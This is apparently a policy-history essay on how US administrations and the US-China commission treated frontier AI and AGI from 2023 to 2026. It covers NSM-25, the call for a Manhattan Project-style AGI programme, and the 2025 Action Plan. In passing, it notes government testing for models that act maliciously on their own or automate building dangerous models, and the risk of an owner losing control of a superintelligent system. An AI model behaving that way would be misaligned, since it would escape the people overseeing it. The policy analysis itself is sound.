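The order gave NIST much of the technical work but did not create a body to do it. Vice President Kamala Harris announced the US AI Safety Institute on 1 November 2023, as a British summit on AI safety opened. The Commerce Department set up the institute inside NIST to test advanced models and write guidance. It had no power to compel anyone, but in August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give it access to major new models before and after release. That October, Biden gave the institute a formal role in national security.

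President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025 through Executive Order 14148, which also revoked many of Biden's other measures (section 2(ggg), according to Counsel Stack). Three days later he told officials to review everything agencies had done under the revoked order. The revocation also removed the main basis for the proposed rule on quarterly reports. It did not affect the Defense Production Act itself, so it did not stop a president from demanding similar reports again.

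By then the industry's wish for regulation had faded as well. When Altman testified before the Senate again in May 2025, he advised lawmakers to "keep doing the things that have worked for so long". Fortune (2025) called his testimony "worlds away" from his appearance two years earlier.

The voluntary commitments remained in place because, as Wang and colleagues point out, the companies had made them separately from the order. The AI Safety Institute also survived, though the Commerce Department turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025. California's legislators adopted the figure of 10²⁶ operations in their own law on frontier models in September 2025. Biden had also used the order to commission a national security memorandum on AI, which he issued as a separate directive in October 2024. The memorandum, *Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial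 Intelligence* (White House, 2024), opens by citing the section of the order that called for it.

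## Frontier AI as a national security asset: the 2024 memorandum

President Biden signed National Security Memorandum 25 (NSM-25) on 24 October 2024, twelve days before the election that returned Trump to office. His 2023 order had treated frontier models mainly as a hazard for companies to report. In the memorandum, he directed the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and several civilian departments to buy and use such models, and to help stop foreign spies from stealing them.

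The White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) is public, but it has a classified annex. A senior official told reporters on the eve of publication, in the White House's *Background Press Call on the U.S. Approach to Harnessing the Power* (2024), that the annex "primarily addresses adversary threats".

### Getting agencies to use general-purpose models

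Biden set three objectives: to lead the world in developing safe AI, to use powerful AI for national security, and to build international rules with allies. Officials talked most about the second. Ben Buchanan, the White House special adviser for AI, explained why in *International AI Policy* (2024), a December interview at CSIS, a Washington think tank. He said the Pentagon had worked on AI for decades and routinely used programs that learned a single job from labelled examples. The memorandum's drafters wanted defence officials to see that large general-purpose models were something new.

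Buchanan also pointed out that the Pentagon had paid for most earlier military breakthroughs, from nuclear weapons to radar, so its experts understood them and could guide their development. It had not paid for frontier AI, and he said, "We have very little control over what companies put out."

Much of the memorandum is therefore about purchasing. Biden gave the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies 30 days to set up a working group on buying AI. The group was to propose simpler rules so that companies without experienced contracting teams could compete. Biden also wanted agencies to share large models where they could, because one general system might replace many separate tools.

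Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, presented the memorandum at the National Defense University on the day of its release. Sullivan (2024), in *Remarks by APNSA Jake Sullivan on AI and National Security*, warned that a rival with worse models could gain the advantage by using them sooner. The United States might have the best team but "lose because we didn't put it on the field". His argument implies that owning the best model achieves little by itself, so it falls short of treating such a model as a decisive strategic asset.

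Biden also told officials to ease visas for AI specialists and speed up permits for data centres and power lines. Sullivan said the country risked falling behind unless it added "tens or even hundreds of gigawatts" of clean power within a few years. He probably would not have asked for that much electricity if he had been confident that AI would soon level off.

The memorandum provided no funding, and Sullivan complained that federal funding for non-defence research had fallen that year. Gregory Allen, interviewing Buchanan at CSIS, said that some of the largest AI providers planned $300 billion of capital spending in 2025, almost half the defence budget. "Aren't you glad the government's not paying for it?" Buchanan replied. On funding, the memorandum was far from passing the commitment test, although Buchanan plainly saw private funding as a strength.

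### What counts as frontier AI, and what a spy might take

The 2024 memorandum defines a frontier AI model as "a general-purpose AI system near the cutting-edge of performance", measured by widely accepted public benchmarks or similar assessments of reasoning, science and overall ability. Unlike the 2023 definition of a dual-use foundation model, this one includes no parameter count or list of dangers. Because the definition is relative to the best systems of the time, an AGI would qualify automatically.

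The memorandum also defines "critical technical artifacts" as information that would make it much cheaper for someone other than the developer to recreate, obtain or use a model's capabilities. Model weights are the main example, and training data and code sometimes qualify. Biden told the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, which reviews foreign deals for security risks, to consider whether a deal would give a foreigner access to such artifacts or to training techniques. The memorandum went beyond the 2023 order, which required reports on weight security, by openly treating models as strategic assets.

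Sullivan went further on espionage than the memorandum's public text. He told his audience that it made threats against the American AI sector "a top-tier intelligence priority", which would mean more money and staff. In the public version, Biden gave National Security Council staff and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) 90 days to review the country's intelligence priorities and recommend changes to help identify foreign threats to AI developers and related industries such as chipmaking. The 90 days ended on 22 January 2025, two days after Biden left office.

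Sullivan may have been describing the classified annex, or a decision officials had already made in practice. The public text also gave ODNI 180 days to identify the critical points in the AI supply chain and the most likely ways foreign actors could disrupt them. Developers could expect warnings and help from the government, but Biden did not require them to meet a security standard.

### Testing by agreement

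An official briefing reporters called the memorandum a "formal charter" for the AI Safety Institute. Biden made the institute the main point of contact for private developers and gave it 180 days to pursue voluntary tests of at least two frontier models before their release. The testers were to find out whether a model could help with cyberattacks, speed up work on biological or chemical weapons, behave maliciously on its own, or "automate development and deployment of other models with such capabilities".

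The usual explanation of how AGI might lead quickly to superintelligence is that an AI system could build more capable AI systems. The memorandum lists this ability among the things to test for, alongside weapons and hacking, but does not discuss what would follow if a model had it.

The institute's tests were unclassified. Biden assigned classified testing for cyberattack risks to the National Security Agency, and for nuclear and radiological weapons risks to the Energy Department. The Energy Department had to complete an initial evaluation of a frontier model within 30 days of receiving it and, where appropriate, test modified versions that might perform better than the original.

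If testers concluded that a model could do serious harm to the public, the institute would tell the developer and recommend precautions, but it had no power to delay the release. Buchanan said at CSIS that companies' engineers welcomed the institute's help because they knew little about subjects such as biology. The memorandum fails the control test because the government could look at a model only if the developer agreed.

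### What agencies could not do with AI

The memorandum's rules bound the government much more tightly than they bound companies. The White House's *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024), published the same day, requires military AI to operate within "a responsible human chain of command and control". The full text in AGORA's *National Security Memorandum on AI* (2024), part of an archive of AI policy documents, has nine prohibitions. National security agencies could not use AI to:

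- profile or track people solely because they exercised constitutional rights;
- unlawfully suppress free speech or the right to a lawyer;
- unlawfully disadvantage people because of characteristics such as race, sex, disability or religion;
- infer someone's emotions from personal data without a lawful and justified reason;
- infer someone's religion, ethnicity, politics or sexual orientation from biometric data alone;
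- estimate civilian casualties before a strike without rigorous testing and trained human oversight;
- make the final decision on a person's immigration status, including asylum;
- circulate intelligence analysis based solely on AI output without a clear warning;
- remove a human from steps critical to a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons.

A longer list of "high-impact" uses required a risk assessment, realistic testing and human oversight. The list included malicious software that could rewrite itself or spread without supervision. An agency's chief AI officer could waive these safeguards for up to a year, and renew the waiver, if following them would create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The officer could not waive the nine prohibitions.

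Officials expected the rules to speed up adoption, because staff who are unsure what the law allows tend not to experiment. Sullivan compared the rules to early railway safety standards, which let trains run faster. Nearly all the prohibitions concern familiar abuses and errors, and most would have made sense well before ChatGPT. Only the nuclear rule addresses how much power people should ever hand to a machine, and it would apply equally to a simple program and an AGI.

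### How close the text comes to AGI

In the public memorandum, Biden called AI "an era-defining technology" and wrote that the forces behind its recent progress (better algorithms, more efficient chips, growing investment and more training data) "show little sign of abating". He added that AI "may continue to become more powerful and general-purpose". The public memorandum does not use the terms "AGI", "artificial general intelligence" or "superintelligence".

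This is the closest he came to a forecast, and he hedged it with "may" and a reminder that nobody can predict technological change with certainty. He didn't say how general AI might become, or when. The text fails the naming test because it describes systems becoming more general but not a system that matches people. The orders on testing cover "current and near-future" systems, but as in the 2023 order, this doesn't amount to a statement that AGI is expected soon.

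Biden credited radar, the Global Positioning System and nuclear propulsion with giving the United States "a decisive edge", but he wrote about AI in terms of leadership and the risk of "losing ground to strategic competitors". Buchanan later said that the memorandum put AI on a par with the earlier technologies, and the historical passage was clearly meant to suggest this. But a country can recover lost ground, and Biden never wrote that a rival's lead in AI might be permanent.

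### What Sullivan and Buchanan said

Sullivan's speech came closer than the memorandum to describing AGI. He said some experts expected AI capabilities to keep growing exponentially, "building on themselves to unlock paths we didn't know existed", perhaps "well within this decade". Others thought that progress had slowed or soon would, and that applying existing systems would matter most. He called this degree of uncertainty unprecedented and said the government had to prepare for every possibility between the two. He did not use the term "AGI" or say which experts he believed.

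In January 2025, with three days left in office, Sullivan called the news site Axios with a warning. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025), he believed that the next few years would determine whether AI led to catastrophe and whether China or America prevailed. The article's most dramatic phrases, about "God-like powers" and a race that makes the Manhattan Project look tiny, are the reporters' paraphrase. Sullivan himself said, "I personally am not an AI doomer," but warned that failure could be "dramatic, and dramatically negative", through the spread of lethal weapons, job losses and misinformation.

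Sullivan told Axios that the state and AI developers would need "a new model of relationship" because of "the sheer capability in the hands of a private actor". He said this might consist of regulation and some government support, or of "something more ambitious than that". Three months earlier, Biden had asked the developers to cooperate voluntarily.

In March 2025, after Buchanan had left the government, the *New York Times* columnist Ezra Klein published an interview with him titled "The Government Knows A.G.I. Is Coming". Understanding AI's *Nobody knows what to do about AGI* reports that Buchanan thought transformative AI was likely to arrive before the end of the decade, and that he had been trying to persuade journalists and policymakers to take the possibility more seriously. CJR's *Q&A* (2025) quotes Klein as saying that people from AI laboratories and from government kept telling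 him "It's really about to happen".

### Did insiders already expect AGI?

Senior officials may well have expected AGI soon and kept the word out of their documents. They had thought about it by 2022, when Sullivan organised a planning exercise in the White House Situation Room on an AI arms race with China. The Verge's *Jake Sullivan is furious that Trump destroyed his AI foreign policy* lists the arrival of AGI among the possibilities the exercise covered. Buchanan also seemed to avoid the subject in public while he was in office. When Allen brought up AGI at CSIS, Buchanan described the shift to general-purpose systems "without getting into the AGI discussion".

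Allen made a related point about the October 2022 chip controls, saying that officials must give the reasons the law requires but need not give every reason they had in mind. He asked whether frontier AI had been one of the unstated reasons. Buchanan said he had long been convinced of its importance to national security, but would not speak for his colleagues.

Buchanan gave the Klein interview in March, about six weeks after leaving office. He may have become more confident over the winter, and he no longer had to defend wording that many agencies had agreed on. Sullivan's speech is therefore better evidence of what the White House thought in October 2024. It shows that the White House took a fast path to very powerful AI seriously but did not treat it as the most likely outcome.

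Sullivan confirmed this in August 2025 on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, in the episode *Jake Sullivan on Navigating AI Uncertainty and Managing Competition with China*. He said that officials had to plan for powerful AI within a couple of years as "a distinct possibility", but he did not think it was certain to arrive by 2027, 2028 or even 2030. He said he had taken the possibility very seriously in office, though he found ideas such as recursive self-improvement hard to grasp. Klein's title therefore overstates the case, since at least one very senior official did not claim to know.

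Gary Marcus, in *Ezra Klein's new take on AGI*, objected that Klein was too certain that AGI was imminent. His objection concerns the technology. Even if Buchanan was wrong about AGI, he could still have believed in it while he was helping to shape policy.

The orders themselves are a stronger objection. Biden told agencies to adopt commercial models and protect the companies that made them, but he did not tell anyone to build a government model, buy a developer or prepare to take one over. This was a remarkably mild response if officials thought a private company might soon hold a decisive weapon.

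But they could still have expected AGI soon. Biden had three months left and no new money from Congress, and his advisers believed that private companies were the source of America's lead. Someone who expected AGI by 2030 could sensibly have decided to protect those companies, build them more power stations and restrict China's access to chips. The AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* describes American policy in roughly these terms, with the government under both Biden and Trump as "chief enabler" of the companies racing to AGI. But an official who only wanted American firms to stay ahead in ordinary AI would have supported the same measures, so the measures are weak evidence of when anyone expected AGI.

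The lack of a contingency plan is more telling. Sullivan said the government had to be ready for everything from a plateau to explosive growth, yet the public orders hardly distinguish between these possibilities. Biden did not ask any agency to judge when AGI was close or decide what to do if a developer announced it. The closest equivalents were the institute's work on benchmarks for general reasoning and its annual report on the models it had tested. The annex may contain more. On the public evidence, Buchanan probably thought in late 2024 that AGI was coming fairly soon, Sullivan thought it might be, and the memorandum reflects what both could accept.

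### What agencies had done by June 2026

The American Institute of Physics pointed out at the time that most of the memorandum's deadlines would fall after Biden left office. Only two of the dated tasks were due before 20 January 2025, and both involved setting up committees.

| Due date | Task |
|---|---|
| 23 November 2024 | Set up the working group on buying AI |
| 8 December 2024 | Form a coordination group of agencies' chief AI officers |
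| 22 January 2025 | Recommend changes to intelligence priorities |
| 21 February 2025 | Develop classified tests for cyber risks and, at the Energy Department, tests for nuclear risks |
| 22 April 2025 | Pursue tests of at least two unreleased frontier models and issue safety guidance |
| 21 July 2025 | Report to the president on everything the main agencies had done |
| 17 April 2026 | Issue guidance on biological and chemical research done by computer |

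The clearest progress was on voluntary testing, which OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed to before Biden signed the memorandum. Buchanan said that by 9 December 2024 the AI Safety Institute had examined an OpenAI system released days earlier. He also said that companies were getting federal permits for data centres faster, through work that had begun before October. In January 2025 the administration announced new export controls on chips and model weights, which Sullivan had previewed in his speech.

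It is much harder to tell what happened to the other tasks, because agencies had to report to the president, not to the public, and some of the work was classified. Trump's revocation of the 2023 order also left the memorandum relying on basic definitions from an order no longer in force.

Buchanan had predicted in December "far more continuity than not continuity" under Trump. Sullivan said in August 2025 that the new administration had not discarded the memorandum and seemed to be pushing the Pentagon to adopt AI faster, though he thought the military was still behind. Trump left the memorandum in place for more than 16 months, then replaced it with his own in June 2026.

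## AGI as a prize for a state programme: the 2024 China commission

On 19 November 2024, an advisory commission asked Congress to fund a Manhattan Project-style programme to build AGI. Less than four weeks earlier, Biden had signed a memorandum on frontier AI that never used the term.

Congress created the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (the China commission, or USCC) in October 2000 to study how trade with China affects American security. Congressional leaders of both parties appoint its members. The commission holds hearings, publishes research and sends Congress a yearly volume of findings and non-binding advice, such as USCC's *2024 Annual Report to Congress* (2024).

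Cleveland (2024) announced in *Opening Statement of Robin Cleveland, Chairman* that the commissioners had approved the report unanimously and voted ten of its 32 recommendations particularly important. The AGI programme was one of the ten. Journalists called it the commission's top recommendation. It comes first in the full list, but the list is ordered by chapter.

### What the commissioners asked for

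USCC's *Comprehensive List of the Commission's 2024 Recommendations* (2024) opens with a call for a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. The commissioners defined AGI as systems that are "as good as or better than human capabilities" in every area of thought and would also "surpass the sharpest human minds at every task".

Those are two different standards. A system that matched a competent accountant, programmer and chemist at their work would meet the first but not the second, and the second is close to superintelligence. Congress would need to know when the contractors it was paying had reached the goal, and under this definition it could have argued for years about whether they had built AGI.

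The commissioners made two specific requests of Congress. One was to give the executive branch "broad multiyear contracting authority", with money to match, for leading AI, cloud and data centre companies. Congress normally provides funds a year at a time, and officials generally may not commit to spending in later years without its permission. With the new authority, a department could have signed a five-year contract for computing from an unbuilt data centre, and the builder could have borrowed against the contract. The programme would therefore have worked mostly through existing companies, with the government as a very large and reliable customer. The commissioners did not name a sum, a completion date or an agency to run the programme.

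The other request was for a "DX rating" for "items in the artificial intelligence ecosystem". DX is the top grade in the Defense Priorities and Allocations System, the Commerce Department's rules for ranking government orders under the Defense Production Act. A company must fill an order rated DO, the lower grade, before ordinary commercial orders if necessary to deliver on time. A DX order takes priority over both. The Pentagon has reserved DX for a few programmes, such as nuclear missiles.

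Suppose a factory can finish only one large transformer by June, and has promised it to a shopping centre, an Army base with a DO order and an AGI contractor with a DX order. The contractor gets it because DX orders take priority over all others. The factory also passes the rating on to its suppliers, so the copper and steel for that transformer get priority too. Biden had used the same law, the Defense Production Act, in 2023 to demand information from AI developers, and the commissioners wanted to use it to give those developers priority over other buyers.

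A rating does not add manufacturing capacity, though, and it has no legal force outside the United States. According to USCC's *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024), the chapter behind the recommendation, the Taiwanese company TSMC made the advanced chips designed by Nvidia and AMD "almost exclusively". Washington could have told Nvidia which customers to serve first, but it could not have compelled a plant in Taiwan to prioritise its orders. The "ecosystem" is also very broad and could include chips, cooling equipment and gas turbines. The more things carry the top rating, the less priority it gives each of them, including the missile programmes that already have it.

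### The evidence in the report

The chapter covers AI, quantum technology, biotechnology and batteries, and it mentions AGI only where the commissioners recommend building it. AGI doesn't appear in the section on AI, which runs from page 180 to page 206, or in the discussion of what the competition means for the United States.

The commission drew on consultations with experts, public sources and a hearing held on 1 February 2024. The hearing transcript, USCC's *Current and Emerging Technologies in U.S.-China Economic and National Security Competition* (2024), lists nine witnesses on three panels, which dealt with Chinese products in American networks, China's military use of AI and quantum technology, and commercial technology. The witnesses came from think tanks, a law firm, a security company, a defence software firm and a commission on biotechnology, and none worked for a company building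 frontier models.

Two of the nine said the most about Chinese AI. Ngor Luong, then a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), examined investment, leading institutions and governance, according to CSET's summary of her testimony. Jacob Stokes covered the armed forces, and warned in CNAS's *Military Artificial Intelligence, the People's Liberation Army, and U.S.-China Strategic Competition* (2024) that China's military applications of AI were "still shrouded in secrecy".

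The chapter gives plenty of evidence that China wanted to lead in AI: a 2017 plan to do so by 2030, an estimated $150 billion or more in state-led investment in chips since 2014, and a target of raising national computing capacity by half between 2023 and 2025. All of this would also make sense for a government that wanted better factories, more surveillance and smarter weapons. The military evidence is narrower still. Of almost 2,000 Chinese military contracts from 2020 that the commissioners discuss, 119 appeared to involve AI, and the largest group was for autonomous vehicles.

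The commissioners also describe a language model based on Xi Jinping's political philosophy, which they see as an experiment in "centralized control over AI as a strategic asset". The model is a chatbot that draws its answers from a fixed pool of official documents, and it is a long way from AGI.

USCC put the United States ahead in models, advanced chips and total computing power. Alibaba's chairman, Joe Tsai, had said in April 2024 that Chinese firms were at least two years behind. By June, some analysts thought the best Chinese models had roughly matched GPT-4, but American companies were about to release better ones. Chinese developers also had to prepare thousands of questions that their models would refuse to answer, about half of them on political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party. None of this rules out a race, since the leading country may still want to speed up. But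 it is evidence only that China was trying to catch up in AI generally, not that it was trying to build AGI, as the commissioners needed to show.

The commission did not ask anyone to find out whether China was racing to AGI, although elsewhere in the same list of recommendations it wanted intelligence agencies or the Pentagon to study Chinese purchases of Iranian oil, signs that China was preparing for war, China's military command networks, and weak points in its defence industry.

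The commissioners also refer to "ChatGPT-3", a product that never existed, and call OpenAI, a company, "a closed model". These mistakes don't affect the argument about China, but they suggest that nobody who worked with such systems checked the chapter.

### The commissioners who promoted it

Jacob Helberg, who was also a senior adviser to the chief executive of the software company Palantir, was the most visible advocate. He told Reuters when the report came out that "China is racing towards AGI". In his opening statement at the February hearing, which he co-chaired with Michael Wessel, Helberg described AI as "a factory for intelligence", a system that could solve any puzzle, from finding a flaw in software to locating tanks in a satellite image. He argued that the United States needed "technology dominance" because keeping level with China would mean losing.

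Helberg argued that China has about four times as many people as the United States, so if its workers became as productive as Americans, its economy would be four times as large, and perhaps its armed forces too. That is a reason to stay ahead in every kind of technology, and Helberg did not mention AGI when he gave it. AGI would change the calculation. If machines could do nearly all cognitive work, the number of workers would matter less and the number of chips and power stations would matter more, and the United States was ahead at least on chips.

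In February 2025 two other commissioners, Randall Schriver and Michael Kuiken, discussed the proposal with Axios (2025). Schriver, the vice chair, had been a Pentagon official in Trump's first administration, and Kuiken had advised the Democratic Senate leader Chuck Schumer, so the idea had support from both parties. By then Helberg had left the commission, and Trump had chosen him for a senior post at the State Department.

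### Was China racing?

Evidence may have existed even though the commissioners gave none. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, had said openly before November 2024 that its goal was AGI, and in January 2025 it released R1, a model close to the American frontier. But DeepSeek's goal does not show that the Chinese state had a programme to build AGI, just as OpenAI's goal did not show that the Biden administration had one. Commissioners may also have seen classified material, but the public list of 2024 recommendations does not refer to any classified evidence on AGI. The commission did use a classified annex on technology a year later.

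The most careful account of China's aims to come from the commission is *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a staff paper published in March 2026, which Luong wrote after joining the commission as an analyst. It repeats the 2024 definition of AGI and then distinguishes AGI from what Chinese officials call "general AI". The Chinese term puts "general" first and refers to broadly capable systems, which need not match human intelligence. English translators often render it as "artificial general intelligence" anyway, so readers in Washington can mistake a Chinese plan to develop useful, adaptable software for a plan to build AGI.

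According to Luong, Chinese policy aims to raise productivity and adapt models to particular industries. She describes a theory in which leadership depends on "ubiquitous adoption and iteration" rather than on one breakthrough model. Most Chinese laboratories publish their models' weights, and developers had made more than 100,000 variants of Alibaba's Qwen models by early 2026. A state that believed it was close to a decisive weapon would be unlikely to let its companies release the weights.

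Luong leaves open whether China prefers this approach or has adapted to a severe shortage of chips. She estimates that Alibaba used 1.5 × 10²⁵ operations to train Qwen3-Max, about 3% of the 5 × 10²⁶ that xAI used for Grok 4. A government that lacked the computing power to win a race to AGI might choose another approach, and might change its mind if it got the chips. The claim that China was racing to AGI in 2024 was therefore unproven and probably wrong as a description of state policy, though it was a reasonable worry about what China might do later.

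### Would a programme start the race it was meant to win?

If China was not racing, an American Manhattan Project could have given it a reason to start. The name made this more likely, because the original Manhattan Project made a weapon that the United States then used. Chinese officials reading the recommendation would have had to assume that Washington wanted AGI for similar purposes. A president could instead have compared the effort to the Apollo programme, which was also huge and urgent.

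The programme could also have harmed some existing diplomacy. The commissioners noted in their own chapter that China attended the British summit on AI safety in November 2023 and agreed that month to hold talks with the United States about the risks of advanced AI. Officials from the two countries met in Geneva in May 2024.

Supporters of the programme could answer that the talks had produced little. China had refused to join an American-led declaration on military AI, and had not responded publicly when a State Department official invited it to promise that only humans would control nuclear weapons. It also knew from the American chip controls, in force since October 2022, that Washington was trying to hold it back. These are fair points, and Chinese policy did not depend mainly on the wording of an advisory report. But the chip controls were meant to slow China down, while a state programme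 to acquire AGI first would have led China's leaders to believe that they were about to face something they could not offset, which is a much stronger reason to take risks.

### What would the state add?

American companies were already trying to build AGI without a Manhattan Project. Luong cites an estimate that Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Google spent at least $350 billion on capital investment in AI in 2025, roughly ten times the inflation-adjusted cost of the original Manhattan Project. By the same estimate, China's main cloud providers spent less than $40 billion, though another estimate put total Chinese spending as high as $98 billion.

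Money was thus the weakest reason for a state programme, and security was a better one. A company suffers only part of the harm if China steals its model weights, so it will probably spend less on protecting them than would be best for the country. The government also had no guarantee of access to the best private model, or of any say over who else used it. A programme could have required strong security and government access in its contracts.

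The commission's recommendation does not mention securing model weights, testing models for dangerous abilities or keeping a system smarter than its makers under control. Biden's memorandum had addressed the first two weeks earlier. As written, the programme would have given more money and scarce equipment to the companies that already had the most of both, and required little of them in return.

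### How good is the Manhattan Project analogy?

The comparison conveys urgency and scale, as the commissioners probably intended, but it has several problems as a plan, the first being the order of events. Roosevelt committed in stages, and only after British scientists had estimated how much uranium a bomb needed and how long it would take to build. The commissioners went straight to the full programme without any such estimate for AGI. AI companies had evidence that larger training runs produced better models, which might have served in place of an estimate, but the commissioners did not connect it to AGI.

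The two goals also differ. The first test explosion in New Mexico showed that the bomb worked, but no equivalent test would show that AGI had been achieved. A bomb has few uses except as a weapon, while most of what AGI could do would be ordinary commercial work. Secrecy would be harder as well. General Groves controlled the uranium plants and the people in them, whereas the knowledge behind frontier models is spread among competing firms in several countries, and some of those firms publish their results.

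The Americans built the atomic bomb because they feared that Germany was building one. But the German army had given up on a quick bomb by 1942, and late in 1944 an American scientific intelligence mission in Europe found papers showing how little the Germans had done. Work on the American bomb continued anyway. Roosevelt was right to take the danger seriously in 1941, since underestimating Germany could have lost the war. Still, the race that justified the Manhattan Project was largely imaginary, and an official who invokes the project to justify a race with China should at least want to check whether China is racing.

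The United States also lost its monopoly on the bomb after four years, when the Soviet Union, helped by spies inside the Manhattan Project, tested its own in 1949. Someone who expects AGI to speed up research would reply that a four-year lead in AGI would be enough, because the leader would keep pulling away. That may be right, but the case for the programme would then depend on a claim about self-improving AI that the history of the bomb can't support and the commissioners never discussed.

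### The threat of sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy*, published in March 2025, raised a more radical objection. It argued that a state-run race to superintelligence would fail because other states would intervene. Its authors are not doves. Dan Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt had chaired the 2021 commission, and Alexandr Wang then ran Scale AI, which supplied data to AI developers and worked for the Pentagon.

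A rival might try to stop such a project because it would be at the owner's mercy if the project succeeded, and because everyone might be in danger if the owner lost control of the system. The project would be hard to hide, because huge data centres use a great deal of power and give off heat that satellites can see, and AI laboratories employ too many people to keep many secrets. The rival could start by spying, then covertly spoil training runs, then launch cyberattacks on power stations or cooling systems, and as a last resort bomb the data centres.

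Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call this situation "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. Each power holds back from a bid for monopoly because it expects the others to sabotage the attempt. Hendrycks and his co-authors want the United States to accept this situation and stabilise it, for example by making clear in advance which kinds of project would provoke which response. They also want it to keep chips and model weights away from terrorists, and to make more of its own chips and drones.

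The comparison with nuclear deterrence is looser than the name implies. A missile launch is unmistakable, but an AI model improves gradually and out of sight, so a rival might not know when to strike until it was too late. Destroying one data centre would do little if the owner had copied the weights elsewhere. China would also have to weigh the risk of war with a nuclear power. The threat applies to private companies too. American firms openly say they want superintelligence, so a government that found this intolerable would already have a motive to attack them.

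Sabotage is therefore less certain than *Superintelligence Strategy* implies. The risk of it is still a serious objection to the commissioners' proposal, because a publicly declared Manhattan Project would settle a rival's hardest question, whether the United States was seeking a monopoly. The commissioners did not say how to protect the programme.

### What became of the recommendation

Congress acted on some of the commissioners' other recommendations. In July 2025 it voted to repeal the tax exemption for imported parcels worth less than $800 from 2027, as they had asked. It was much more cautious on AGI. The defence act of December 2025 required the Pentagon to plan for AGI but not to build it. Trump's Genesis Mission, announced the month before, was also presented as comparable to the Manhattan Project, but it was a programme for using AI in science.

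By then the commission had stopped publicly calling for a Manhattan Project-style AGI programme. None of the public proposals in USCC's *Comprehensive List of the Commission's 2025 Recommendations* (2025) mentions AGI. Number 8 refers to a classified annex for a recommendation on "advanced technology competition" with China. That recommendation could repeat the earlier call or propose something different.

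The commission's public proposals on AI in 2025 were about controlling chips and using AI in machines. The commissioners wanted exporters to "rent" the most advanced permitted chips to Chinese customers through the cloud instead of selling them. A year earlier they had treated the cloud mainly as a way round export controls, but now they argued that an American provider could check who its customers were and report suspicious use. They also asked for a task force on robots and other autonomous systems, where they thought the United States might permanently lose an advantage.

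The commission now used its strongest language about quantum computing, where being first could have "irreversible strategic consequences". It said its recommendation presumed that China was racing to build code-breaking quantum computers and probably hiding its best work. Stating this presumption let readers disagree with it, and was more candid than anything the commission had written about AGI. The wording of its 2024 request had assumed a race without saying so.

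Changes of membership may explain part of the shift. Of the seven commissioners listed at the February 2024 hearing, only three were still listed a year later in USCC's *Hearing on Made in China 2025* (2025). Helberg, Wessel and Cleveland had gone, but Schriver and Kuiken, who had explained the proposal to Axios, were still there. DeepSeek's success probably mattered too. It suggested that Chinese companies could stay close to the frontier with far fewer chips, which might make a lead harder to keep than the commissioners had assumed.

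### Why the boldest text came from a body with no power

The recommendation passes the naming test more clearly than any earlier official US text. It passes the nearness test only by implication, since there is no point in racing to something decades away. It comes close to passing the decisiveness test. The commissioners wrote that whichever country led in key technologies would "tip the balance of power in its favor", but they meant batteries and biotechnology as well as AI, and never explained what AGI in particular would do. The word "acquiring" suggests that the state would hold the result, although the contracts they described would have left companies in charge. The commission could offer only advice on the last test, commitment.

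Biden's officials had thought about AGI at least as hard as the commissioners but wrote less about it, because departments had to agree on any statement and then act on it. If the president had announced a race to AGI, the Treasury would have had to find the money, diplomats to explain the decision in Beijing, and the Pentagon to choose which other programmes to delay. The commissioners had to persuade only each other. Their legal task was to look for dangers from China, so missing one would look worse than exaggerating one.

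This freedom made the commission useful because it could put into an official document an idea that people in government were already discussing in private. The freedom also meant that nobody had to work out the cost, choose an agency or produce the intelligence on China before the commission published its recommendation.

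## AI dominance without AGI: the 2025 Action Plan

Two months before President Trump returned to office, the China commission proposed a state AGI programme. Trump ignored the proposal in his first order on AI, Executive Order 14179, signed on 23 January 2025, which made "global AI dominance" the goal of national policy. Six months later three of his advisers published a plan for achieving that goal. "Dominance" is a stronger word than "leadership", which Biden had preferred. It could be a way of talking about AGI without naming it, or it could describe what any government wants for a large and growing industry.

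### The order of January 2025

Trump's order, about two pages long in the Federal Register (2025), gave duties only to officials, whereas Biden had required companies to report on their most powerful models. It gave Trump's advisers on science, AI and national security 180 days to write an action plan, and the White House budget office 60 days to revise two Biden-era memoranda on how agencies use and buy AI.

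The order never mentions China. Trump named only domestic obstacles: existing policies that acted as barriers to American innovation, and the risk of AI systems with "ideological bias or engineered social agendas". He did not define dominance, and he used "leadership" in the title and elsewhere as if it meant the same thing. But a leader may be only slightly ahead, which is far from a decisive advantage.

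The White House published *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) on 23 July, a day after the advisers' deadline. Three men signed its introduction: Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser; David Sacks, a technology investor who advised Trump on AI and cryptocurrency; and Marco Rubio, the secretary of state and acting national security adviser.

### What the plan has in place of AGI

The terms "AGI", "artificial general intelligence" and "superintelligence" appear nowhere in the plan. "Transformative" appears four times, describing new technologies (in a Trump quotation at the front), uses of AI in general, future research "paradigms" and AI in government offices. None of these refers to "transformative AI" in the sense researchers sometimes use, of systems that would change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. Insurance Journal's *'AI Action Plan' Does Not Address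 AGI, Superintelligence, or Alternate Intelligence* (2025) pointed out the omission eight days after the plan was published.

The Action Plan still promised that AI would bring an industrial revolution, an information revolution and a renaissance "all at once", which is at least as grand as most predictions about transformative AI. Its examples were new drugs and materials, new kinds of media, and the reading of ancient scrolls. It also promised that AI would improve workers' lives by "complementing their work—not replacing it". AGI, as most people define it, could replace a great many office workers, so the plan either rejected the idea or didn't take it into account.

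The plan's central claim is about market share. The three advisers wrote that "whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global AI standards" and gain broad economic and military benefits. An ecosystem here means chips, data centres, models and applications, together with the people who build on them. The reasoning, which the drafters left mostly implicit, is roughly that a country that runs its banks and hospitals on American AI will train its engineers on American tools and find it expensive to switch. Its payments will help American companies develop the next generation. This could happen with AI of any ability, much as it did with computer operating systems. The 2021 commissioners had feared that Chinese platforms would win in a similar way.

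The administration's website, *President Trump's AI Strategy and Action Plan*, repeats the sentence but changes "military" benefits to "security" benefits, perhaps because its readers included foreign customers.

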